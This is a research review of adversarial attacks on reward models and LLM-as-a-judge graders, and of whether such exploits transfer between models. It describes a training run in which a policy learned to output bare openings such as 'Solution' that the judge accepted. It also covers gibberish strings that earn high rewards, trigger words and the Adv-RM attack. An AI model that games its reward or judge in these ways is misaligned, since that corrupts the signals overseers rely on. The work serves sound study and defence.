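The Llama-based model that Zhang and colleagues attacked ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, but the attack still worked. Benchmarks of this kind check whether a model scores good readable responses above worse ones. A model could order all of them correctly and still give any reward to gibberish, which the training loss doesn't constrain either. High-ranking reward models are also vulnerable to readable attacks. Bukharin and colleagues fooled three of them more than 80% of the time.

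Changes to the text can make a reward model reverse a correct ranking, even when both answers are sensible. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that uses gradients to find the words in two answers to which the reward is most sensitive. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrites those words without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the reward model scores the worse answer higher. A cruder method, which also reversed rankings, adds a warning to the better answer that it may be harmful or misleading, and a statement to the worse one that it is helpful and safe. A human reader might hesitate over an answer with such a warning, so the rewritten answers are stronger evidence that the models respond to wording rather than content.

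### Judges that accept empty answers

For questions with a known answer, some developers use a language model as a judge in place of a reward model. The judge reads the question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs "Yes" if the response is correct or "No" if it is not. As Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, point out, this verdict depends on a single number:

F = z_No − z_Yes = (w_No − w_Yes)·h + b.

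Here z_No and z_Yes are the judge's raw values for the two words, *h* is its final vector when it gives its verdict, w_No and w_Yes are the weights for each word, and *b* is a constant. The judge accepts the response when F is below zero. A string can therefore make it wrongly accept a response by moving *h* far enough in one direction, as with the linear head of a reward model.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit that came to light when a training run collapsed. The researchers were training a language model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had started to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The exploit emerged from ordinary training, without a deliberate search, because language models often write such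 openings but rarely write gibberish.

The team then tried ten such responses on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openings, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of these answers any question, so every "Yes" is an error.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one question set |
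|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a blank space, on a set of competition mathematics problems. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models' rates may be quite different.

Larger judges were not reliably better. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest error rates, but its verdicts on ordinary responses were close to useless. Error rates rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

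A simpler change, removing the question, had a much larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its error rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. The change helped much less on a set of general reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge that sees the question may work out the answer itself, find that it matches the reference, and output "Yes" while giving the response little weight. If so, the error arises partly because the judge is doing the wrong task, which would make it a different kind of failure from giving gibberish a high reward.

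Li, Wu and Liu replaced the hand-picked responses with a gradient-free search. The search takes the tokens that the judge is most likely to generate next, builds candidates of one to seven tokens from them, and keeps the ones that change a "No" to a "Yes". The resulting strings are ones that a language model might plausibly produce in training. On 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one string worked for more than 90% of the questions.

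That figure overstates the danger of any single string, because a question counts as lost if any string succeeds, and there were 936 strings for one judge on one question set. The median string changed the verdict on about 30% of questions. Each string in these tests was also the whole response. When the team added the strings to a wrong solution instead, the average success rate was 58.1% on Omni-Judge, a specialised judge for mathematics, 27.5% on a small Llama model, and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

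### Strings that contain reserved tokens

One of the winning strings that Zhang and colleagues print may not be a fair test, because it repeats a reserved token many times. Meta set this entry in Llama's vocabulary aside for future use, and it does not stand for any text that people write. The repetition probably comes from how the attack converts Qwen's token numbers to Llama's. Qwen's vocabulary is longer, and the attack replaces any number past the end of Llama's list with the last number on it, which belongs to this reserved token.

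A high reward for a string full of rare or reserved tokens may be weak evidence of what the reward model learned from preferences. Training barely adjusts the embedding of a token that hardly ever occurs in the training data, so the token's effect on the reward may be arbitrary. Developers can also delete reserved tokens before scoring a response, so a high reward for a string full of them may reflect a missing input check.

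The main result does not seem to depend on the reserved tokens, however. Reshuffling the vocabulary leaves special tokens in place, so an ordinary word can never become one. The string that Zhang and colleagues print from this attack on the Llama-based model contains no special tokens, and the attack earned higher rewards than the one that produced the reserved tokens. The attack on the Qwen-based model that used Llama's vocabulary converted tokens in the opposite direction. Every Llama token number has a place in Qwen's longer list, so there were no surplus numbers to map to a single token, and 97.9% of responses still beat GPT-5.

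The evidence is less clear for the reshuffled vocabulary on the Qwen-based model, where the printed string includes the markers that Qwen models place around their reasoning. One printed string also doesn't show what the other 799 contained. Deleting all special tokens from the winning responses and scoring them again would be a more direct test.

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on judges, discarding every string that contained a special symbol, a marker for the speaker's role, a phrase announcing an answer, or a verdict word such as "Yes". On Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, the success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so nearly all of its apparent weakness came from text that a filter could remove. On a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters, the rate fell only slightly, from 98.3% to 94.5%. That judge accepted the response "Okay," for 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on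 the question set.

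## The view that the exploits are shared

On one view, these searches succeed because models with a common source share weaknesses. Classifiers for the same task often learn from the same dataset, and developers have built many open reward models on a handful of base models. If a dataset happens to link a word to a label, or a base model handles some kinds of text oddly, every classifier or reward model built from it can acquire the same weakness, and a string found on one will often work on the others.

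The best evidence comes from classifiers of short texts, where researchers have traced individual triggers to word counts in the training data.

### Words that give away the label

In the classic 2019 work, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers against small networks trained on one dataset using ready-made word vectors. Pretrained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have since replaced such networks as classifiers.

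They attacked natural language inference classifiers as well as film review classifiers. A natural language inference classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which the premises are photo captions and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

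One classifier labelled 89.5% of entailment examples correctly. Adding the single trigger word "nobody" to the front of each hypothesis reduced that to 0.15%, and the classifier labelled 99.43% of the examples as contradictions.

However, "nobody" is a negation, and a reader might also take "nobody a man is playing music" as a denial. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in a fact-checking model. Eight of the paper's 18 best triggers were words such as "nothing" and "nobody", which changed the meaning of the claims as well as the model's verdicts. Good triggers were harder to find when the search also had to preserve a claim's meaning. The result for "nobody" is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than the 99.43% figure suggests. But other triggers, such as "championship", are not negations. With "championship" in front of the hypothesis, the same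 classifier got only 0.06% of entailment examples right and labeled 98.4% neutral.

To find out where these words came from, Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ].

Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypotheses, divided evenly among three classes, and "asleep" occurs in 900 of them, including 870 contradictions. The word and the class occur together in 0.29% of hypotheses. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.3% × 1/3 = 0.1%. The PMI is the log of the ratio between these, log 2.9, or about 1.06. A PMI of zero would mean no link, and the maximum with three equal classes is log 3, or about 1.10.

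A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would reach that maximum by chance. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word in every class. In the example, this lowers the PMI of "asleep" to about 0.89 and the PMI of the one-off word to less than 0.01.

They then looked up 30 trigger words, ten for each target label. Of all the words in the dataset, "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. By my count of their published percentiles, 23 of the 30 words were above the 95th percentile for their target label, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

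The exceptions were mostly words meant to push the classifier towards entailment, such as "conspicuous" and "environments". Even the best of these triggers lowered accuracy on contradiction examples by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers recognise entailment by the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which a fixed word cannot increase.

High PMI might only correlate with whatever makes a trigger work, so they also ran the test in reverse. They chose words for their high PMI with contradiction, without any gradient search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. Accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". Crowd workers who need a false statement about a photograph can easily write that the people in it are naked or watching TV, and the classifiers had learned to associate such words with contradiction.

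Any model trained on this dataset can learn the same habit, which is what the shared view predicts. The search used the gradients of two classifiers, and Wallace and colleagues kept a third for testing, with a different kind of word vector. The five best triggers lowered its accuracy on entailment examples by 90 points on average, slightly more than on the two classifiers they had searched. (On models that answer questions about a passage, word counts explained less, although the triggers still worked to some degree on models outside the search.)

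### Finding the same triggers without the data

If triggers reflect the training data, a search should be able to recover them from a trained model alone. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *MINIMAL*. Starting from the word "the" repeated, they first searched for texts that a classifier assigned to a class with high confidence. For negative film reviews, this produced strings such as "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived". They then ran the usual search for a universal trigger on a few hundred of these artificial texts instead of real examples.

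On the inference task, the searches with and without real data both found "nobody". On film reviews, the search with real data found "worthless endurance useless" and the search without it found "useless endurance useless". Each phrase cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Both phrases contain plainly negative words, despite a filter meant to exclude them, so the close match is better evidence about the method than about hidden weaknesses.

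The inference results are more informative. Classifiers can label about 67% of this dataset correctly from the hypothesis alone, which should be impossible if the labels depended on how the two sentences relate. Singla and colleagues built artificial hypotheses without using premises and still found words, such as "zebras" and "monkeys", that cut accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to below 1% on two quite different classifiers. But the classifiers did not share every exploit. "Whatsoever" cut one classifier's accuracy to 0.6% but left the other's at 43%, although both were trained on the same examples.

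### Names and other odd words

It is harder to explain why "zoning tapping fiennes" made positive film reviews look negative to a classifier. None of the three words expresses sentiment or is an obvious sign of a bad film, and Wallace and colleagues give no PMI for them.

The trigger for the opposite direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Word frequencies in the dataset partly explain this effect. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that "comedy" was among the three most frequent words in the dataset's positive reviews, after removing very common words. "Comedy" was also not on the list of banned sentiment words.

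Names may have a similar explanation. The dataset has only 8,544 training sentences, so an actor's surname may occur in just a few reviews, all favourable or all unfavourable. A classifier could then learn to treat the name as evidence of sentiment. The link would be a coincidence in the data, so any model trained on those sentences could learn it, but there would be no reason to expect it in a classifier trained on other reviews. Counting the labels of the reviews that mention "fiennes" would be a simple check.

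One of Singla and colleagues' triggers offers some support for this view. "Compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", which contains two surnames, cut accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3% to 8.1% on the classifier they searched, and from 86.9% to 35% on a second classifier with different word vectors. "Compassionately" may account for part of the effect, but the effect clearly does not depend on the first classifier's exact weights.

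Word counts explain another of Wallace and colleagues' results less well. They ran a character-level search on the ELMo classifier, which builds its word vectors from spelling, and found that "u^{b" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. No reviewer writes "u^{b", so the classifier cannot have learned to link it with bad films. The classifier may have generalised from the spelling of real words, or the string may work because of an accident of the classifier's weights.

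### How much word counts explain in transformers

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient search with word counts as ways to attack a transformer, a version of LEGAL-BERT that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Gradient search found an eight-token trigger, "##purchased another opponent shall testify unless actuarial opponent", that cut the classifier's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. (The two hash signs mark a word fragment.) Eight words chosen from word counts, for their high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with fair clauses, cut it only to about 76%.

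PMI works poorly here because about 90% of the clauses are fair. A word that occurs only in fair clauses is just 1.11 (1/0.9) times as common there as in the whole dataset, so its PMI cannot exceed about 0.11. Many rare words reach that ceiling by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore also used local mutual information, which multiplies the PMI by p(word, class) and so favours frequent words. Eight words chosen this way cut accuracy to about 60%.

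| Task | No trigger | Trigger from gradient search | Words chosen from counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment examples, one word (Wallace and colleagues) | 89.5% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Positive film reviews, three words (Arockiaraj and colleagues) | 91.0% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Unfair clauses, eight tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 80.1% | 16.9% | about 60% |

Word counts reproduce nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the inference task, about two-thirds of it on film reviews and about a third on unfair clauses. The studies differ in too many ways to treat this as a trend. In the film-review study, for example, the search could use sentiment words and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which might also make a human reader hesitate.

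The part that word counts leave unexplained may also be shared between models. Counts treat each word separately, but transformers also learn from word combinations and word order, and different transformers could learn the same combinations. *MINIMAL* includes a possible example, the trigger "insisting sacrificing either", which cut the accuracy of ALBERT, a transformer trained to recognise paraphrases, from 95% to 45% on one class. The trigger contains no obvious clue to whether two sentences mean the same thing. Finding out whether the cause lies in the data would require testing the trigger on other models trained on the same sentence pairs.

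### Predictive features that people do not notice

The most influential argument for shared exploits comes from image classifiers. Slight changes to the pixels of a dog photo can make a classifier label it a cat, even though people still see the same dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changed pixels contain real evidence of "cat" that people do not perceive. Many researchers had regarded such errors as quirks of the model.

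They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

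A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. For example, they labelled an image of a dog "cat" if the classifier now classified it as a cat. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

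The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It would have learned nothing useful about real cats if the changes had exploited only quirks of the first classifier. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7%.

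This also explains transfer, since two models that learn the same non-robust features will make the same mistakes when someone manipulates those features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the strange dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the altered images.

They acknowledge that other causes may exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that they do. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%). They then made altered images that fooled one classifier but not a group of others that differed only in their random seeds. New classifiers trained on these images reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Image classifiers therefore have some weaknesses in common and some that are specific to one classifier.

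When the search could alter each pixel by up to 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40% of the successful images barely affected the other classifiers. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradients favour shared features because those features influenced the model most during training.

### What carries over to text

The core of the argument also applies to text, because a text classifier trained only for accuracy will use any signal that predicts the label, including the word "tv" in a hypothesis. People can see the word but do not notice that it predicts contradiction. The word also fits the definition of a non-robust feature, because an adversary who may add one word can put "tv" in any hypothesis. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) covers such cases with a category of non-robust features that predict the label only because of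 how the dataset was built.

The perturbation limits carry over less well to text. An altered photo of a dog still shows a dog, so an image search stays near real data. A search for high-scoring gibberish can replace every token, and the result may be nothing like the model's training text. Image searches found shared features when given more freedom, but a text search with more freedom could end up in regions where training shaped the model very little.

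A text version of the relabelling experiment would help to settle this. Researchers could add a different trigger to each review, label each review with the classifier's incorrect prediction, train a new classifier on these reviews and test it on ordinary ones. One universal trigger would not be enough, because the new classifier could memorise it.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on language models rather than scorers in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for unreadable strings from which two small models could reconstruct an ordinary sentence, then asked other models questions about the content. The other models answered 80% of questions about invented facts correctly, compared with 98% when they read the original sentences and 54% when they read the same words shuffled among stray symbols. Text that looks like noise can therefore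 carry information that several models extract in the same way.

They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions in this unreadable form, with the answers left in plain English. The results were about as good as with readable instructions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can learn much from the answers alone. On one common-sense test, a Llama model scored 60% after training with no instructions, 58% with the unreadable ones and 53% with the readable ones. The strings also had to preserve a sentence's meaning, which is not required in a search for high reward.

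### What reward models inherit from their base models

Reward models may have a second source of shared weaknesses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The researchers scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked the words by reward.

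One comparison used two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words as the worst thing.

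The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If both groups followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer at the top of the rankings. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

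A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a result that looks more like an exploit. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst. If the rankings reflected a consistent view of authority, this difference would have reversed between the two questions. The Llama-based models seem to reward the words themselves, regardless of the question.

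#### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten models came from several developers and differed in size and training data, so comparing them cannot by itself isolate the effect of the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the underlying language models. In theory, training a language model π₁ on a reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from π₁, produces a model π₂ whose log probabilities have shifted in proportion to the reward. Conversely, one can treat the difference between any two language models' log probabilities, log π₂ − log π₁, as a reward that would turn the first model into the second.

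The raw difference gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, because a tiny probability has a very large negative logarithm. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average probability of the token:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 tokens shared by the two vocabularies. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only the double asterisk that begins bold text. Gemma's preference for that marker suggests another possible reason why a Gemma-based reward model gave such a large bonus to "LOVE" in bold in the earlier searches. The bonus may have come partly from the base model rather than from annotators.

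#### Training on identical preferences

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same preference pairs and settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 pairs and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another, and scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps.

With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two-thirds of training. Larger datasets reduced it further, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. The effect sizes above come from the ten public models, so they do not measure the gap in this experiment.

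In other comparisons, the differences persisted. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and their gap with Llama-based models remained after training on 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve the base model's biases.

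These results are evidence that reward models share exploits when their base models come from the same family, and evidence against sharing across families. Preference training adjusts the rewards for the responses it covers, but a reward model's scores for other responses may still depend on how its base model represents text.

### From single words to long gibberish

"Love" and "Freedom" are both sensible answers to the question, so a preference for one over the other is a shared bias rather than a shared exploit. The classifier triggers are exploits, but most consist of one to three real words, whereas the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 was 2,048 tokens long and included code fragments and scraps of several languages.

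Word counts are unlikely to explain such a string. A token like "BrowserAnimationModule" is rare in preference data, and after smoothing, its PMI with the preferred responses would be close to zero. Base models are trained on far more code and languages, so they are a more likely source of any shared weakness. But Christian and colleagues' weighted comparison of base models deliberately gives almost no weight to tokens that neither model would generate, and gibberish consists largely of such tokens. If the base model is the cause, a string found on one Llama-based reward model should also score highly on others, and less well on those built on Gemma or Qwen.

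## The view that the exploits are idiosyncratic

On this view, training determines how a model scores ordinary text but leaves its scores for strange text largely to chance. A string that exploits one Llama-based reward model should therefore often fail on another, even if both were trained on the same preference pairs.

### Underspecification

A system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply this idea to trained models. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers usually test on such data, so they can't tell these models apart. Which model they get depends on arbitrary choices such as the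 random seed.

A reward model with only two internal features is enough to show how this can happen. Its reward is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the feature values for a response. Suppose h₁ tracks whether the response answers the question, while h₂ is zero for anything a person would write and large for certain mixtures of code fragments. For one training pair, a step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights by

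Δw = η σ(r_r − r_c)(h_c − h_r),

where η is the step size and h_c and h_r hold the feature values of the chosen and rejected responses. People wrote both responses, so h₂ is zero in each, and the second entry of h_c − h_r is zero too. This holds for every pair, so w₂ never moves from its random starting value.

Suppose two training runs both learn w₁ = 1, but w₂ starts at 0.4 in run A and at −0.3 in run B. The two models give identical rewards to every ordinary response, so no benchmark made of ordinary responses can distinguish them. A string with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 50 gets +20 from A and −15 from B.

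With one free feature, about half of all runs would share A's positive weight, so the string would often transfer by chance. Real reward models have thousands of features. If 1,000 of them were free and each run drew their weights independently, the string best suited to A's combination of weights would typically move B's score only about 3% as much as A's, up or down.

Selection adds to the problem. A string's score can be thought of as the sum of a part shared with other models and a part specific to the model being searched. Keeping the highest-scoring strings favours those whose model-specific part is unusually high. If two models' scores for candidate strings had a correlation of 0.3, a string that scored 8 standard deviations above the mean on the first would, on average, score only about 2.4 above the mean on the second. The top scorer in an exam tends to score lower on a retake for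 the same reason.

Chance plays a smaller part in real training than in the two-feature model. When two reward models are built on the same Llama model, a given mixture of code fragments is likely to move their internal vectors in similar ways. Often only the linear head starts from random values. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step and so shrinks those that the data do not support.

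### Telling an accident from a flaw in the data

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a model must use a misleading clue to fit the training data as accurately as possible. Their examples include a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The link between "nobody" and contradiction in the inference dataset is a similar clue. A structural flaw should appear in every model trained the same way, whereas underspecification makes identically trained models fail in different ways.

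D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in choices that leave held-out accuracy unchanged, such as the random seed, then stress-tested the copies on specially designed inputs. If all the copies do equally badly, the flaw is structural. If their results vary, the training pipeline is underspecified. They found that results varied in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Some models that differed only in their seed had learned different shortcuts.

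The same test would work for triggers. Someone could train ten copies of a film-review classifier with different seeds, search for a trigger on one of them, and try it on the other nine. If accuracy on positive reviews fell from 90% to 30% on all ten, the trigger's effect would come from the data or design they share. If accuracy fell to 30% on the first copy but ranged from 30% to 90% on the others, much of the effect would be specific to the first copy.

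The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe use inputs such as noisy images or examples from particular groups of people, rather than strings optimised against one model, so applying their results to gibberish is an extrapolation. Gibberish is much further from the training data than a noisy photograph, so the copies' scores on it should depend more on chance. But if the copies share a base model, they may still score gibberish similarly.

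### Ten reward models compared

If training leaves much to chance, reward models with similar benchmark scores should still score unusual responses differently. Christian and colleagues tested this by comparing how their ten Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models ranked every possible one-token answer to the "greatest thing" question.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Every pair of models had a positive τ, but the values varied widely. In a related test, the models ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two should rank higher. The average τ between two models was 0.55, so on average they put about 78% of item pairs in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and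 another chose the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

Two of the ten came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same preference data. On the one built on Gemma, the lowest-scoring single tokens were mostly slurs, profanities and words about violence. On the one built on Llama, they were mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". (In the searches for longer responses, code fragments came last on the Gemma-based model too.)

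The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, since their average τ with the website visitors' ranking was only 0.29. Some of that gap may exist because the website shows a picture of each item, but some could be error that the models share. Most of the models gave higher rewards to more common English words, even when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

#### What the 27% measures

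Christian and colleagues compared the rankings of ten models in all 45 possible pairs. Whether the two models in a pair had the same base model alone explained 27% of the variance in how similar their rankings were.

The 27% is the share of the differences in how alike pairs of models are that the base model explains, not the share of a model's ranking that comes from its base model. Even if all ten models agreed on almost everything, the base model could still explain 27% of the small differences that remained. Each model also appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual model can affect the result considerably.

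#### What the other 73% contains

The comparison can't show that the remaining 73% is due to accidents of training, because no two of the ten models differed only in their random seed. They differed in size, developer and preference data, and in some cases in training method.

Much of the remaining variation also follows a pattern. Christian and colleagues found that the base model and the distance between two models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard together explained 80% of the variance. Leaderboard position is probably a proxy for things such as the quality of the preference data, which affect both a model's benchmark score and its ranking of single words. Developer and size each predicted similarity too, but added little once leaderboard distance was included.

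The remaining 20% or so of the variation in similarity includes chance and all the differences in data and method that the two predictors miss. It is therefore a rough upper limit on how much of the variation could be accidental, not an estimate of the actual amount. Even the limit holds only if the leaderboard positions do not themselves partly reflect luck.

Small design choices can also change how a model handles unfamiliar text. An implicit reward model computes the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the response, instead of using a linear head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that implicit reward models tend to do worse than ordinary ones on text unlike their training data, even with the same base model, training data and loss function. The implicit models rely more on superficial cues from individual tokens. This kind of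 difference would fall within the 73%, but one would expect it in most models with that design, so it is not an accident of one run.

Christian and colleagues later trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on identical preferences, but this experiment does not measure chance either. They fixed the random seeds, so the difference between base models cannot be compared with the difference between seeds. They argue, with good evidence, that the base model's influence is systematic, unlike quirks that vary with the seed. In all 21 pairings of a Llama language model with a Gemma one, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" over "Love" than the Gemma model did.

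All of this evidence concerns one-word answers and short phrases, many of them sensible, so evidence about bad responses that score highly has to come from attacks.

### An attack that looks for disagreement

The best evidence for accidental exploits comes from Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues used to train a language model to write responses that a reward model overrates. An automated attack has to distinguish bad responses with high rewards from good responses. Asking people to judge every response would be too expensive, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. If the target model gives a response a high reward and the second model gives it a very low one, the response is probably bad.

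Call the target R₁ and the second model R₂, both rescaled so that their rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the language model in training earns

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

provided that R₁(x, y) is above a threshold. The threshold is the average reward that the target gives to the original language model's responses to the same prompt. A response below the threshold incurs a fixed penalty large enough to make it worse than any response above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so a low score from the second model counts for far more than a high score from the target.

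#### Two reward models that differ only in their seed

In the cleanest test, Bukharin and colleagues used two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same preferences. The two differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples. The preferences came from a larger reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, rather than from people, so its rewards could be used as the true measure of quality.

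Under the looser of two standards, an attack succeeds if the target scores the attack's response higher than another response and the larger model scores it lower. Under the stricter standard, the response has to score above average on the target and almost two standard deviations below average on the larger model. The table gives results for the test prompts.

| Method | Looser standard | Strict standard |
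|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Training a language model on the target's reward alone | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Rewriting in another style, such as biblical prose (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Using a response to a different prompt (RRM) | 0% | 0% |

For each prompt, Adv-RM generated four responses and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. Still, for every test prompt it found a bad response that the target rated above average, even though the two models had the same base model and data. If every exploit came from the data or the base model, the second model would overrate the same responses, and an attack that penalises high scores from the second model would have found little.

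Another of their measurements fits the idea of underspecification. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and response quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attack's responses. Disagreement on ordinary text seems to be mostly noise, but strong disagreement on strange text suggests that at least one model's score has little to do with quality.

The attack's success depends heavily on its objective. Its strict success rate on prompts from the training set was 92.9%, but this fell to 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weight in the objective. It fell to zero without the threshold, perhaps because the language model could then get the highest reward by writing text that both reward models scored low.

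#### A different weakness in each large model

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench, this time with an entirely different reward model as the second model. Four people judged roughly 50 pairs for each target and method, without knowing which method had produced which response.

| Target | Second model | Weakness found | Adv-RM success | Success of training on the target alone |
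|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, built on Gemma 2 | Nemotron 70B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B, built on Llama 3.1 | An unreleased NVIDIA model | Gibberish in the middle of a long response | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Nemotron 70B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The attack found a different weakness in each of the three targets, which looks like strong support for the idiosyncratic view. If the models shared most of their weaknesses, one might expect the attack to find the same one more than once.

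The exploits may also differ between models because reinforcement learning tends to settle on one pattern that works and repeat it. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their attack's responses are not very diverse. The attack on the Skywork model may have settled on repeating the prompt without ever trying to leave out punctuation, so the Skywork model could have the punctuation weakness too. Finding out requires a transfer test, which scores each attack's responses on the other targets. Bukharin and colleagues also ran such a test.

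The choice of second model also limited which weaknesses the attacks could find. The attacks on the Skywork model and Nemotron 340B both used Nemotron 70B as the second model, so neither could exploit a weakness that Nemotron 70B shared. If all three models overrated gibberish in the middle of a response, for example, both attacks would have avoided it.

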